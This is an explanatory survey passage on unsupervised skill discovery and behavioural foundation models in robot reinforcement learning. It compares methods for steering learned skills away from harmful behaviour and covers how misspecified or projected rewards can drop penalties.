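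Unwanted behaviour is also common in simulators. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) used METRA to train a simulated cheetah from camera images, and it flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. When it was given numbers describing its body instead of images, it still rolled over more than half the time. Neither METRA's objective nor DIAYN's specifies whether flipping is desirable, and researchers have judged it differently. Eysenbach and colleagues counted flips among DIAYN's successes, while Yang's team wanted to avoid them because they could damage a real robot.

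### Can people leave the bad skills unused?

One reply is that a harmful skill does no harm if nobody runs it, and *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The paper trained a simulated ant with METRA and scored its skills on three movement tasks, each with a penalty for entering a forbidden area. On a task with a hole to avoid, METRA's skills averaged 224, but the best one scored 1,193. The best skill from the paper's own method, which had guidance about the hole during training, scored only slightly more, at 1,252. But on a task that confined the ant to a certain range, METRA's best skill scored 265, compared with 674 for the guided method.

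So a collection of mostly bad skills can contain a good one, but finding it required someone to first write a reward function that penalised the right areas.

The reply also doesn't address damage done during training. In the vase example, half of the robot's skills break the vase, and it practises all of them equally often. Over 10,000 episodes it would break about 5,000 vases. This doesn't matter in a simulator, which supplies a new vase each time, but a physical robot does the damage before anyone can reject the skill. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which describes skill discovery on real robots, gives falling as an example of a skill that can damage the robot itself.

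A program, rather than a person, often picks the skills. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, tested what such a program does with unsafe skills. An agent practised moving around a circular room with four hazardous areas. A controller then learned to reach goals by choosing a new skill at every step. It received a reward for reaching the goal but no information about the hazards. The table shows its success rate and average safety cost.

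| Skills available to the controller | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD (rewards straight-line distance) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD (LSD guided by preferences) | 98.5% | 6.7 |

With LSD's skills, the controller reached almost every goal but often went through the hazards, since nothing in its reward discouraged this. Guidance during practice nearly halved the controller's contact with the hazards but didn't eliminate it, perhaps because a skill that is safe from the centre of the room, where the agent practised, can be unsafe when the controller starts it elsewhere.

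Even a controller that is penalised for unwanted behaviour may lack good skills to choose from. Luan and colleagues trained one to reach goals with a simulated cheetah and penalised it for flipping. Its average score was about 45 with their guided skills and no more than 33 with skills from any of the other methods they compared. However, the results varied so much between the five training runs that this is weak evidence on its own.

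### Writing the constraints in advance

One way to prevent harmful skills is to forbid them before training starts. In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (SASD), Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for robot arms that handle objects. In an earlier version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, they explain that skill discovery encourages exploratory and dynamic movement, so a large share of the learned skills may be too dangerous to use.

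The user of SASD defines safety constraints, and a neural network called a safety critic learns to predict whether the robot will violate them. Training then steers the skills away from predicted violations. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* uses a similar constraint, which shows how this works:

$$C(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i c_{t+i}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Big]\le 0$$

Here *c* is the cost the designer assigns to each step, and *C* is the discounted total cost the robot should expect if it runs skill *z* from state *s*. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, only a skill with no chance of falling satisfies the constraint. Pseudo-reward can't compensate for a violation, however distinctive the skill is. In practice, the critic has to learn the costs from experience and can make mistakes.

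Constraints suit harms that a designer can list and a robot can detect. Hussonnois and colleagues object that constraints depend on the user's knowledge and can't adapt to unsafe situations that are unknown until the agent discovers them. For example, Alice, whose robot drove into lava, would have had to think of lava beforehand to write a constraint against it.

Making skill discovery safer may also limit what the agent learns. Cathomen and colleagues note that safer methods often learn less diverse skills or can handle only smaller problems.

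### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise harm that they didn't think to forbid. Two methods by Hussonnois and colleagues therefore ask a person to watch pairs of short recordings during training and choose the better one. A neural network learns a reward function *r* from the choices, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}, \qquad R=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

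*P* is the probability that the person prefers recording A to recording B, and *R* is the total learned reward in a recording. If A's total is 3 and B's is 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts *r* until the predictions fit the choices.

Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), the method from 2023, uses the learned reward to determine where the agent should be diverse. It scales the reward from 0 to 1 and learns skills only in the region of states that score at least β. CDP builds on Explore, Discover and Learn, and uses the comparisons to supply the distribution of states that method needs.

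The designer still has to choose β. Hussonnois and colleagues tested three values on a simulated cheetah that was supposed to run backwards. At 0.3, the skills covered only short distances. At 0.9, they went further, but their speeds were similar to one another. The speeds varied most at 0.5.

The comparisons can also show which features matter. When the discriminator received the cheetah's full state, the agent learned nothing relevant to running backwards. Hussonnois and colleagues then gave the discriminator the output of the reward network's last hidden layer, which should represent whatever the preferences depended on. The cheetah learned to run backwards at different speeds, much as it did when the researchers chose velocity by hand. However, a program rather than a person made the comparisons in this test, using the cheetah's standard reward with its sign reversed. The information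 about direction therefore came from a reward function.

Identifying a region of good states doesn't guarantee that an agent will take a good route to it. In the room with four hazards, CDP's agent learned to reach safe places but sometimes took an undesirable route.

### How HaSD trades diversity against preferences

Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), the 2025 method, addresses this by applying the preference reward to every step:

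$$r_{\text{HaSD}} = \alpha\, r(s,a) + \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

The second term is LSD's pseudo-reward, which has the same form as METRA's. At first α is 0, so the agent learns to move about and produces behavior worth comparing. Training then cycles through collecting comparisons, updating the learned reward, and updating the skills.

HaSD adds the two rewards, so a large enough diversity reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. Suppose that crossing a hazard takes the robot 3 units further along its skill's direction, and that the preference reward for crossing is −2. The robot gains 1 by crossing if α = 1, but loses 1 if α = 2 and should go round. The comparisons can't determine which value of α is right, because they contain no information about how much extra diversity is worth.

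Hussonnois and colleagues therefore also trained a version in which α is an input to the policy. The agent practises with a range of values, and the user picks one afterwards without giving more feedback. In the circular room, the agent ignored the hazards at α = 0. As α rose to 1, it avoided them more reliably, but its skills covered less of the room.

With 40 comparisons, HaSD satisfied the preferences no better than LSD, which received none, but its performance improved with 400 and 1,400. In most of the experiments, a program compared the recordings using a hand-written reward function, so there was no limit on feedback. In one trial, Hussonnois and colleagues made 1,400 comparisons themselves, which took an hour. They trained a reward network on these choices and used it to simulate a person during skill discovery. The results were slightly worse than those with the hand-written function.

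This is encouraging about how much effort is involved, but they knew the task well, and a position in the room has only two coordinates. With more complicated simulated robots, including a four-legged one, LSD failed to learn useful skills, so HaSD had to rely mostly on the preference reward.

Guidance can also increase useful diversity. In another room, the stated preference was for the robot to push a box as far as possible. With all five robots tested, HaSD's skills moved the box over more of the floor than those of LSD, whose training didn't specifically favor moving the box.

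A comparison can only convey a preference about something that differs between the recordings. If the robot breaks the vase in both, the person's choice doesn't show whether they mind. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) extends preference learning to many people, with the goal of preserving the criteria they share.

### Showing the agent what to do

A short video can convey a good deal about a movement that is hard to describe in a formula. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, use this in a method called DoDont. A person supplies videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour, usually four of each. A classifier, the instruction network, learns to estimate the probability *p̂* that a step comes from a desirable video. DoDont multiplies METRA's pseudo-reward by this number:

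$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

A step of length 1 in the skill's direction therefore gets a reward of 0.9 if the classifier is 90% confident that the step looks desirable, and 0.1 if it is 10% confident.

In one experiment, the desirable videos showed a four-legged robot running and the undesirable ones showed it moving at random. With METRA alone, the robot mostly learned to roll, but with DoDont it learned to run upright in various directions and covered more ground. Kim and colleagues also replaced the classifier's output with a hand-written running reward. This worked for the cheetah but worked poorly for the four-legged robot, which has more joints to coordinate. For that robot, showing the behaviour was more effective than writing a formula for it, but the videos showed agents that could already run, so somebody had already solved that problem.

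More complex bodies seem to need more detailed examples. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid whose policy controls 69 numbers at every step. When it was trained with METRA, its head, arms and legs moved independently and more or less at random. Rho and colleagues started from 20 recorded motions of five kinds, such as walking and punching. They gave each motion its own direction on a map, then used a DIAYN-style reward to train the humanoid to imitate those motions and explore the directions between them. The humanoid learned the motions and variations on them, though the choice of recordings largely determines the kind of variations it learns.

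### Asking a model to judge

Yang and colleagues replace the person's videos with a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Their method, FoG (Foundation model Guided), gives each state a score *f* and multiplies METRA's pseudo-reward by it:

$$r = f(s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

The score is 1 for a desirable state and α for an undesirable one, with α between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the guidance weaker, the opposite of its effect in HaSD. Most experiments used α = 0, so the agent received no reward for moving into an undesirable state.

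When the agent receives numbers describing its body, the researchers describe the environment to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short program that computes the score. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the body has tilted more than 90 degrees.

For images, the score comes from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists. A person writes two descriptions, such as "the simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "the simulated two-leg robot flips over". The score is 1 if the image is closer to the first description and α if it is closer to the second.

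Yang and colleagues tried rewarding an agent with CLIP's scores alone, but the scores were too noisy to teach movement, and the agent learned to hold a static pose. In FoG, METRA's reward encourages the agent to move, and CLIP's scores are used only to select which movements to reward.

Multiplying the two can have an unintended effect, though. METRA's pseudo-reward alone adds up to zero over a round trip. But with FoG and α = 0, an agent earns 5 by moving five units forward while upright, then loses nothing by moving five units back while upside down. It could repeat this and earn another 5 each time. Running forward would still earn more wherever there is room, so a robot would be most likely to learn the loop in a confined space.

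Yang and colleagues present the multiplication as equivalent to changing METRA's distance measure, which would avoid the loop. But their derivation treats the scores of neighbouring states as equal and divides by the score. Neither step works where the score drops from 1 to 0, and the proposed loop depends on crossing that boundary.

### FoG, DoDont and the colour of the floor

On the cheetah trained from images, FoG flipped least often among the methods that learned to travel. It covered about as much ground as METRA, which flipped in over 70% of episodes. DoDont flipped in more than 35%, and a version of DoDont that used CLIP to sort the videos flipped in 50% of episodes.

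Yang and colleagues trained each agent with only three random seeds, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The reduction from METRA to FoG is large enough to be convincing, but the comparison with DoDont is less straightforward.

In the FoG experiments, DoDont's classifier learned to rely on the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture. The floor was coloured because METRA needs this when it learns from images, and the classifier received the same images. It was more than 97% accurate by the end of its training, yet it gave high scores to flipped postures that it hadn't seen before. The agent was therefore maximising a reward for being over the right part of the floor.

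Kim and colleagues avoided this in their original work by showing the classifier images with a plain floor and training the agent on numbers describing its state. Yang's team used images for both, reasoning that FoG needs nothing else. The videos in their test also came from trained FoG agents. The experiment shows that DoDont is vulnerable to misleading details in its videos, but not how often DoDont flips when people use it as Kim's team did.

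When the aim was to keep the robot out of part of the room, a hand-written function that scored 1 for safe areas and 0 for hazardous ones worked best, ahead of FoG. FoG's users had to describe the areas by colour, with phrases such as "the underneath plane is Yellow-Orange", because the images contained no other sign of direction. FoG's advantage is with qualities that are hard to put into a formula. Yang and colleagues asked for a humanoid that was "twisted" as it moved, then showed ten people pairs of videos. The viewers picked FoG's robot as more twisted than METRA's 90% of the time.

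### Putting names to behaviours

A preference for one kind of movement can make an agent neglect the others. If people usually prefer recordings of running, for example, the agent may learn many ways to run and no way to jump. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) presents SRSD, a method in which people name behaviours instead of ranking them. A person watches a short segment and either assigns it to a category, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant.

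A network *q* learns from these labels to predict the category. SRSD also divides the skills equally among the relevant categories, and each skill receives a reward for looking like its own category:

$$r_{\text{rel}}=\log\frac{e^{q(c_z\mid s,a)}}{\sum_{c}e^{q(c\mid s,a)}}$$

Here *c_z* is the category assigned to skill *z*, and the sum includes the irrelevant category. The fraction is the network's predicted probability of *c_z*, so the reward is 0 when that probability is 1 and negative otherwise. The network resembles DIAYN's discriminator, except that people chose what its classes mean.

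SRSD adds this to a reward for telling skills apart and a reward for exploring. The weight on *r*_rel starts at zero and grows as labels arrive. To avoid wasting people's time, SRSD uses the network's current predictions to pick segments that probably show something relevant. This step raised the share of labels that were relevant from 15% for a simulated four-legged robot and 2% for a hopper to more than half for every robot tested.

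Hussonnois and colleagues also prove a result about how efficiently SRSD uses feedback. Suppose a segment is irrelevant with probability *p*, and otherwise belongs to one of *n* equally common categories. A label is informative if the segment is relevant, which has probability 1 − *p*. For comparisons, they assume that someone first chooses a category and then draws two segments at random. The pair is informative only if the first segment belongs to that category and the second doesn't:

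$$P_{\text{comparison}}=\frac{1-p}{n}\left(1-\frac{1-p}{n}\right)$$

The table gives the results when half of all segments are irrelevant.

| Relevant categories | Label informs about some category | Label informs about one chosen category | Comparison informs about the chosen category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the paper's notation, the chance of a useful label is O(1), so it doesn't shrink as categories are added, while the chance of a useful comparison is O(1/|C|), where |C| is the number of categories. With 16 relevant categories, 100 labels would include about 50 useful ones, but 100 comparisons would include only about three. This favors labels, but the 50 useful ones still have to cover 16 categories, which leaves about three for each. The result also depends on choosing the category before seeing the segments.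 If people could see a pair before saying which category it was relevant to, comparisons would lose much of their disadvantage.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. In one, an agent moved around a circular room where 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors were the relevant categories. HaSD, extended to handle several preferences, covered the sectors noticeably less well when there were four or more, while SRSD still covered them fairly evenly. On benchmark tasks for four simulated robots, SRSD usually did better than HaSD after further training on the task, but without that training the difference was too small to be sure of.

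In these main experiments, a program supplied the labels using the reward functions of the benchmark tasks. The relevant categories were the same tasks on which Hussonnois and colleagues later tested the agent, so SRSD's advantage over methods without feedback comes partly from labels that contained information about the test.

They also ran a small trial in the circular room with four categories, giving 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, even though the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside a target sector and the program rejected them. SRSD seems to tolerate a fair amount of disagreement, at least in a simple room.

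### Spreading a few labels over many states

COLLIE, the method by Luan and colleagues, is designed to use even less feedback. It usually needs only 40 short segments, each labelled good, neutral or bad. It then uses METRA's map to extend the labels to other states. A state close to a good one on the map gets a weight near 2, and a state close to a bad one gets a weight near 0. The agent's pseudo-reward is METRA's pseudo-reward multiplied by this weight.

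In a test where a simulated ant was supposed to stay in the north, 97% of the squares it visited with COLLIE were in the permitted area, compared with 20% for METRA, which was given no information about the rule. In a test with a permitted range, the figures were 81% for COLLIE and 24% for METRA. Here too, a program gave the labels, following rules the researchers had written.

COLLIE assumes that states a step apart are usually about equally desirable. That is reasonable for a robot walking towards a forbidden area, but not for one breaking a vase. The whole and broken vase are at most one unit apart on METRA's map. Suppose they are exactly one unit apart, a person has labelled the whole vase neutral and the broken one bad, and no good state is nearby. COLLIE's formula then gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the robot still earns some reward for moves it makes after breaking the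 vase.

Luan and colleagues prove that using the weights to classify states gives an error rate less than twice the lowest possible rate. However, the proof assumes that the number of labels grows without limit, which is far from 40.

### What people still have to specify

Each method replaces a task reward with something easier to provide, but a person or a program still has to decide what counts as good. The table lists what that decision involves for each method and a weakness researchers identified.

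| Method | What someone has to specify | What went wrong or could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SASD | Safety constraints | The list can omit hazards nobody foresaw |
| CDP | Comparisons and a threshold | The agent reached good places by bad routes |
| HaSD | Comparisons and the weight on them | With 40 comparisons, the agent satisfied preferences no better than without any |
| DoDont | Good and bad videos | A classifier learned the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture |
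| FoG | Descriptions and a weight for bad states | Strict guidance kept a robot near its starting point |
| SRSD | Categories and labels | Simulated labels often disagreed with people's |

FoG ran into difficulty when Yang and colleagues used it to try to stop a four-legged robot from flipping. With α = 0, the robot flipped in less than 20% of episodes but hardly went anywhere. Raising α to 0.1 gave the robot some reward for undesirable states, yet it eliminated the flips and let the robot explore much more. Although the description of what they wanted stayed the same, they had to find the right weight by experiment, as designers do with ordinary rewards.

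People also usually want several things at once. When Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah to avoid flipping and stay out of the right-hand area, it stopped flipping but still entered the area. They report that agents with several instructions may follow only one, or ignore them all and stay still. One reason is that a state has to satisfy every instruction to earn the full score, so each added instruction leaves fewer states in which the agent can learn to move.

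Even guidance that exactly matches the designer's intent may not be enough. Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE in a simulated room with hazards and replaced the labels with a hand-written signal that they treated as ideal. Only 37% of the squares the robot visited were safe, compared with 28% for METRA without guidance.

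## What happens when a task reward arrives after training?

People can also leave the agent's practice unguided and specify the task afterwards with a reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues did this when they continued training DIAYN's best-scoring skills on benchmark rewards. Newer systems skip the further training and return a policy within seconds. Either way, someone has to write the reward, so it matters how faithfully the agent follows it and how soon people notice any mistakes in it.

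### The first common test

Early methods were hard to compare because researchers often tested them on different tasks with different learning algorithms. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) set up a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each, such as running, flipping or reaching a particular corner. An agent practises for up to 2 million steps without a reward, then receives a task reward and trains for another 100,000 steps. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as one trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

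They compared eight methods that differed only in their pseudo-rewards. Three reward the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict well, two reward it for visiting a wide variety of states, and three, including DIAYN, reward it for learning skills.

The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. The skill-based methods did worst as a group, and none had the highest average score on any task. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance stayed flat or fell with more practice. When the agents received numbers describing their bodies instead of images, starting from random weights worked about as well as most of the methods. The theorem about the best starting point assumes an idealised learner, so this doesn't contradict it.

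*Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) called the poor performance of skill-based methods surprising and proposed CIC, the method with an exploration bonus that METRA later outperformed. The test may have been somewhat unfair to skill-based methods, because every agent just continued training from the weights it had learned before the reward arrived. Laskin and colleagues suspected that these methods in particular needed a better way to adapt.

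Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, blamed the policy and the critic, a network that predicts future reward, which the agent carried over from practice. Both had been trained on the pseudo-reward, which disappears after practice. Rajeswar and colleagues instead had the agent learn a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to. This knowledge stays useful because the environment works the same way whatever the reward. The table shows scores for agents that learn from images.

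| Agent | Practice without reward | Learned world model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 18% |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 77% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | 94% |

When the task reward arrived, the researchers always kept the world model and discarded the critic. They kept the policy for the walking robots but not for the arm, because an agent that has learned to head far from its starting point may keep missing a nearby target. With a world model, practice helped on average for every family of pseudo-rewards, including the skill-based one. This suggests that skills were more useful for collecting varied experience than as behaviours to build on, much as in Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration.

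### Forward-backward representations

A score of 94% left little room for the benchmark to measure further improvement. Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to remove the second round of training, which is the aim of a behavioural foundation model. Many of these models use forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.

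The method rests on the *successor measure*, written M^π(s′|s,a). This is the discounted number of visits an agent can expect to make to state *s′* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π. It resembles state occupancy, but it starts from a chosen state and action and counts visits instead of shares of time. Multiplying the visits by the reward in each state gives the value of the action:

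$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s')$$

The visits depend on the environment and the policy, while the reward depends only on the task. An agent can therefore learn about visits in advance and wait for the reward. For a robot, a full table of visits would be impossibly large, so FB compresses it into two neural networks:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

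The forward network *F* summarises where the agent is heading, and the backward network *B* summarises how to reach *s′*. Each network outputs *d* numbers. The term ρ(s′) is how common *s′* is in the agent's data. As in DIAYN, the code *z* selects a policy, but here *z* is a list of *d* numbers that can vary continuously, so the model has a policy for every direction *z* can point.

Putting the second formula into the first gives

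$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n B(s_i)\,r(s_i)$$

The task vector is *z_r*. To compute it, the system applies the new reward function to a sample of stored states, multiplies each reward by *B*'s output for that state, and averages the results. It then runs the policy whose code is *z_r*, which picks the action with the largest F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r, the highest value under the policy's own predictions. If those predictions are correct, the policy is optimal and needs no further training.

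The agent prepares by drawing codes at random. For each code Z, it trains *F* and *B* to predict its future visits and trains the policy to choose actions with a high FᵀZ score. This is circular, because *F* has to describe policies that keep changing as *F* changes. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) describes a simpler version that learns *F* and *B* only for the behaviour that produced the data, then derives the policies from them.

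Touati and Ollivier prove that if the two networks reproduce the successor measures exactly, the model returns an optimal policy for any reward function. In practice *d* is limited, typically to tens or hundreds, and the data have gaps. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested the approach on tasks from the 2021 benchmark. With a good set of stored experience and no fine-tuning, it reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on each reward.

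### Learning from human movement

Controlling a humanoid is much harder, because unguided exploration rarely produces anything useful. FB training also gives little indication of which policies the model should use its limited capacity to represent. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that plain FB models tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

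Their remedy, FB-CPR, adds about 29 hours of motion capture, in 8,902 recordings without task labels of people walking, dancing, doing household activities and so on. The system turns each recording into a code by averaging *B* over its states. It then trains a discriminator to distinguish the recorded states from those the agent visits when it runs the same code, and gives the agent extra reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded. DIAYN also uses a discriminator, but rewards the agent when its skill is easy to identify.

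Tirinzoni and colleagues gave the finished model 45 reward functions for a simulated humanoid. On average it achieved 61% of the reward earned by agents trained separately for each function, and a larger version reached 72%. It needed about 12 seconds per reward function: seven to score the stored states, three to find the task vector and two to run the episode. An idealised planner earned about 18% more, but took at least half an hour per episode.

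Tirinzoni and colleagues also showed 50 people clips of the FB-CPR model and of the separately trained agents. The raters judged that the two completed the reward-based tasks about equally often, although the separately trained agents had earned more reward. They rated the FB-CPR model more human-like in 83% of the comparisons and the other agents in 4%. The researchers attribute the difference to underspecified rewards. For example, a reward for moving forward may not specify what the arms should do, and the model learns this from the recordings.

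This is good evidence that earlier learning can fill gaps in a reward. But here that learning came from recordings of human movement, and it extends only as far as they do. The model has trouble with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of the recordings. The team also removed recordings that involved objects, and the model receives information only about its own body, so it could not use a reward that depends on an object such as a vase.

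### Six penalties for a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a physical humanoid, the 29-joint Unitree G1. They trained the model in simulation with 40 recordings, each several minutes long, and transferred it to the robot without further training. A single model could follow recorded dances, hold a requested pose, recover from kicks and respond to rewards for walking, sitting or raising its arms.

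Rewards can also be combined. The task vector is an average of reward times *B*, so adding two reward functions adds their task vectors. Li and colleagues added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms, and the robot did both.

The training was not entirely reward-free, however. They added six hand-written penalties, which apply to every policy the model learns:

| The robot pays a penalty for | Weight |
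|---|---|
| Approaching the limits of its joints | 10 |
| Poor ankle roll | 4 |
| Slipping feet | 2 |
| Touching its own body | 1 |
| Poor foot orientation | 0.4 |
| Abrupt changes of action | 0.1 |

The weights aren't directly comparable because each penalty measures something different. Li and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalties. Motors behave in complicated ways near a joint's limits, which the simulator doesn't model well, and the strain can damage the hardware. The robot also places its feet less precisely in reality than in simulation, which makes it unsteady. Without the penalties, the robot used large control inputs and became highly unstable.

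In simulation, removing the penalties barely changed the test scores, and some scores improved, so the scores alone would not have shown that anything was missing. The designers had to use the physical robot, and experience with earlier robots, to learn what else they wanted from every movement.

Making the model robust also made it worse at tasks specified by rewards. To prepare it for a real robot, Li and colleagues varied the simulated robot's mass, friction and other properties, and limited the policy to information the real robot can sense. Compared with an idealised model trained without either change, it did about 26% worse on these tasks but only 2% worse at following recorded movements. The researchers suspect that the varied training data made it harder to infer from a reward what the robot should do.

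### How a penalty can disappear

To compute a task vector, the model projects the written reward onto its learned features. This replaces the reward with the closest match the model can build from those features, measured by average squared error. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) notes that this projection can remove crucial parts of the task. If the reward is orthogonal to every feature, its projection is zero.

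Suppose the robot in the room with a vase has a model that has learned only one feature, *x*, which is −1 on the left of the room and 1 on the right. The designer wants the robot on the right with the vase intact, so she writes a reward equal to *x*, with 4 subtracted if the vase is broken. The stored data contain each of the four possible states equally often.

| State | Feature *x* | Written reward | Feature × reward | Reconstructed reward |
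|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase whole | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Left, vase broken | −1 | −5 | 5 | −1 |
| Right, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, vase broken | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |

The task vector is the average of the fourth column, (1 + 5 + 1 − 3)/4 = 1. The reconstructed reward is therefore 1 × *x*, and the penalty has vanished. The robot will go right by the quickest route, even if that takes it through the vase. A heavier penalty wouldn't help. With a penalty of *P*, the average is

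$$\frac{1+(1+P)+1+(1-P)}{4}=1$$

whatever the value of *P*.

The result also depends on which states the robot happened to store. Suppose that most broken vases in the data are on the right, so that the four rows make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the states. The task vector is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.2. The same written reward now produces the opposite behaviour, and the robot goes left and stays there, because the model associates being on the right with a broken vase.

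Real models have far more than one feature, and FB training tends to pick out those that matter for where the agent can go in the long run. It might well produce a separate feature for a vase that stays broken, but it seems more likely to leave out something brief, such as a hard bump against a person's leg.

Li and colleagues found that repeating the calculation with different random samples of stored states could return different policies. With a reward for raising the robot's arms, the policies did so in several acceptable ways. With a reward for standing still, a few policies did very badly. Samples from human recordings worked better for ordinary walking, while samples from the agent's own experience worked better for turning on the spot and crouching.

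### How far the returned policy falls short

Not every error in the reconstructed reward matters. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a limit on the loss:

$$V_r^{\text{best}}-V_r^{\text{returned}}\;\le\;\|\Delta M\|_1\cdot\|\Delta r\|_\infty$$

The left side is the written reward that the designer loses by getting the best policy for the reconstructed reward instead of the best policy for the written one. On the right, Δr is the largest error in the reconstructed reward, and ΔM is the difference between the two policies' expected visits. In the vase example, Δr is 4. If the vase stands in a corner that neither policy goes near, both policies make the same visits, so ΔM is zero and the designer loses nothing.

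Least squares minimises the average error in the reward, regardless of how that error affects behaviour. If a task gives a high reward in a few rare states, least squares can fit the other states well but fit the ones that define the task poorly. Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts with the least-squares solution, then adjusts the task vector to widen the gap between the reconstructed rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. This adjustment takes about a second and doesn't require retraining the model.

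This raised the success rate on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from 28.7% to 35.1%, averaged over five ways of learning features. It also improved the performance of the humanoid model trained with FB-CPR on 42 of 45 tasks, though generally by less. Only the task vector changed, so the model must already have contained the better policies.

Adding features doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one maze, Tu and colleagues increased the number of features from 50 to 500 without adding reward samples. The success rate fell from 74% to 9% with least squares and from 88% to 80% with BLS.

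But BLS can't recover a feature that the model never learned. If the model learned only *x*, every task vector gives a whole vase and a broken one the same reward. The adjustment also sorts states into two groups, so it treats a mildly disappointing state and a disastrous one alike. That suits tasks with a clear goal better than tasks with a rare, serious harm to avoid.

Sikchi and colleagues instead improve the task vector through experience. Their agent tries policies in the environment, collects the written reward and searches for a better vector, leaving the model's policy network unchanged. Across four behavioural foundation models and 64 tasks, this raised performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. The humanoid gained the most, about 40% after 20 episodes of their method, LoLA. Its first policy had therefore earned at most about 71% of the reward that the same network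 could obtain with a better task vector.

Those gains don't carry over to every kind of task. When Tu and colleagues allowed 20 episodes of adaptation on their navigation and manipulation tasks, LoLA averaged 27.7% and ReLA, Sikchi and colleagues' other method, averaged 20.8%, compared with 28.7% without adaptation. These tasks give a reward only for success, so a few episodes may contain little to learn from. LoLA also has to reset the environment to states the agent has visited before, which is usually impossible outside a simulator.

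Searching can still help a physical robot if the trial and error takes place in simulation. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the G1's torso and had it stand on one leg. The robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds with the original code, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with a code found by searching.

Larger changes to the environment cause a different problem. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained an FB model on rooms whose walls and doors moved between episodes. The model learned to head for the right door when its data came from a single layout, but when the data mixed layouts, it averaged its predictions over them and returned a policy that suited none. The researchers added a network that infers the current layout from a short stretch of movement without rewards.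 This version and a related one earned up to twice as much reward as the methods they were compared with.

### Trying a reward and correcting it

Reward-free training delays the need to write a reward function but doesn't remove it. A behavioural foundation model can also accept a goal state or a demonstration, but when someone gives it a reward function, it produces the best-matching behaviour it can find, even if the function doesn't express what they meant.

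The effects of a bad reward can appear within a few seconds of writing it, rather than after a whole training run. But a model that has practised a wide range of behaviour may already be able to exploit it, for example by circling the lagoon in CoastRunners. Methods that improve the task vector would make this worse, because they make the agent follow the written reward more closely, including its mistakes.

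As with reward-free exploration, rewards become quicker to try and correct. At 12 seconds each, a person could try 50 reward functions in ten minutes and watch the behaviour each one produces. This works best for faults that are obvious in a short clip and for behaviour that is safe to try. A simulator makes behaviour safe to try, but it can also hide faults, as the six penalties show.

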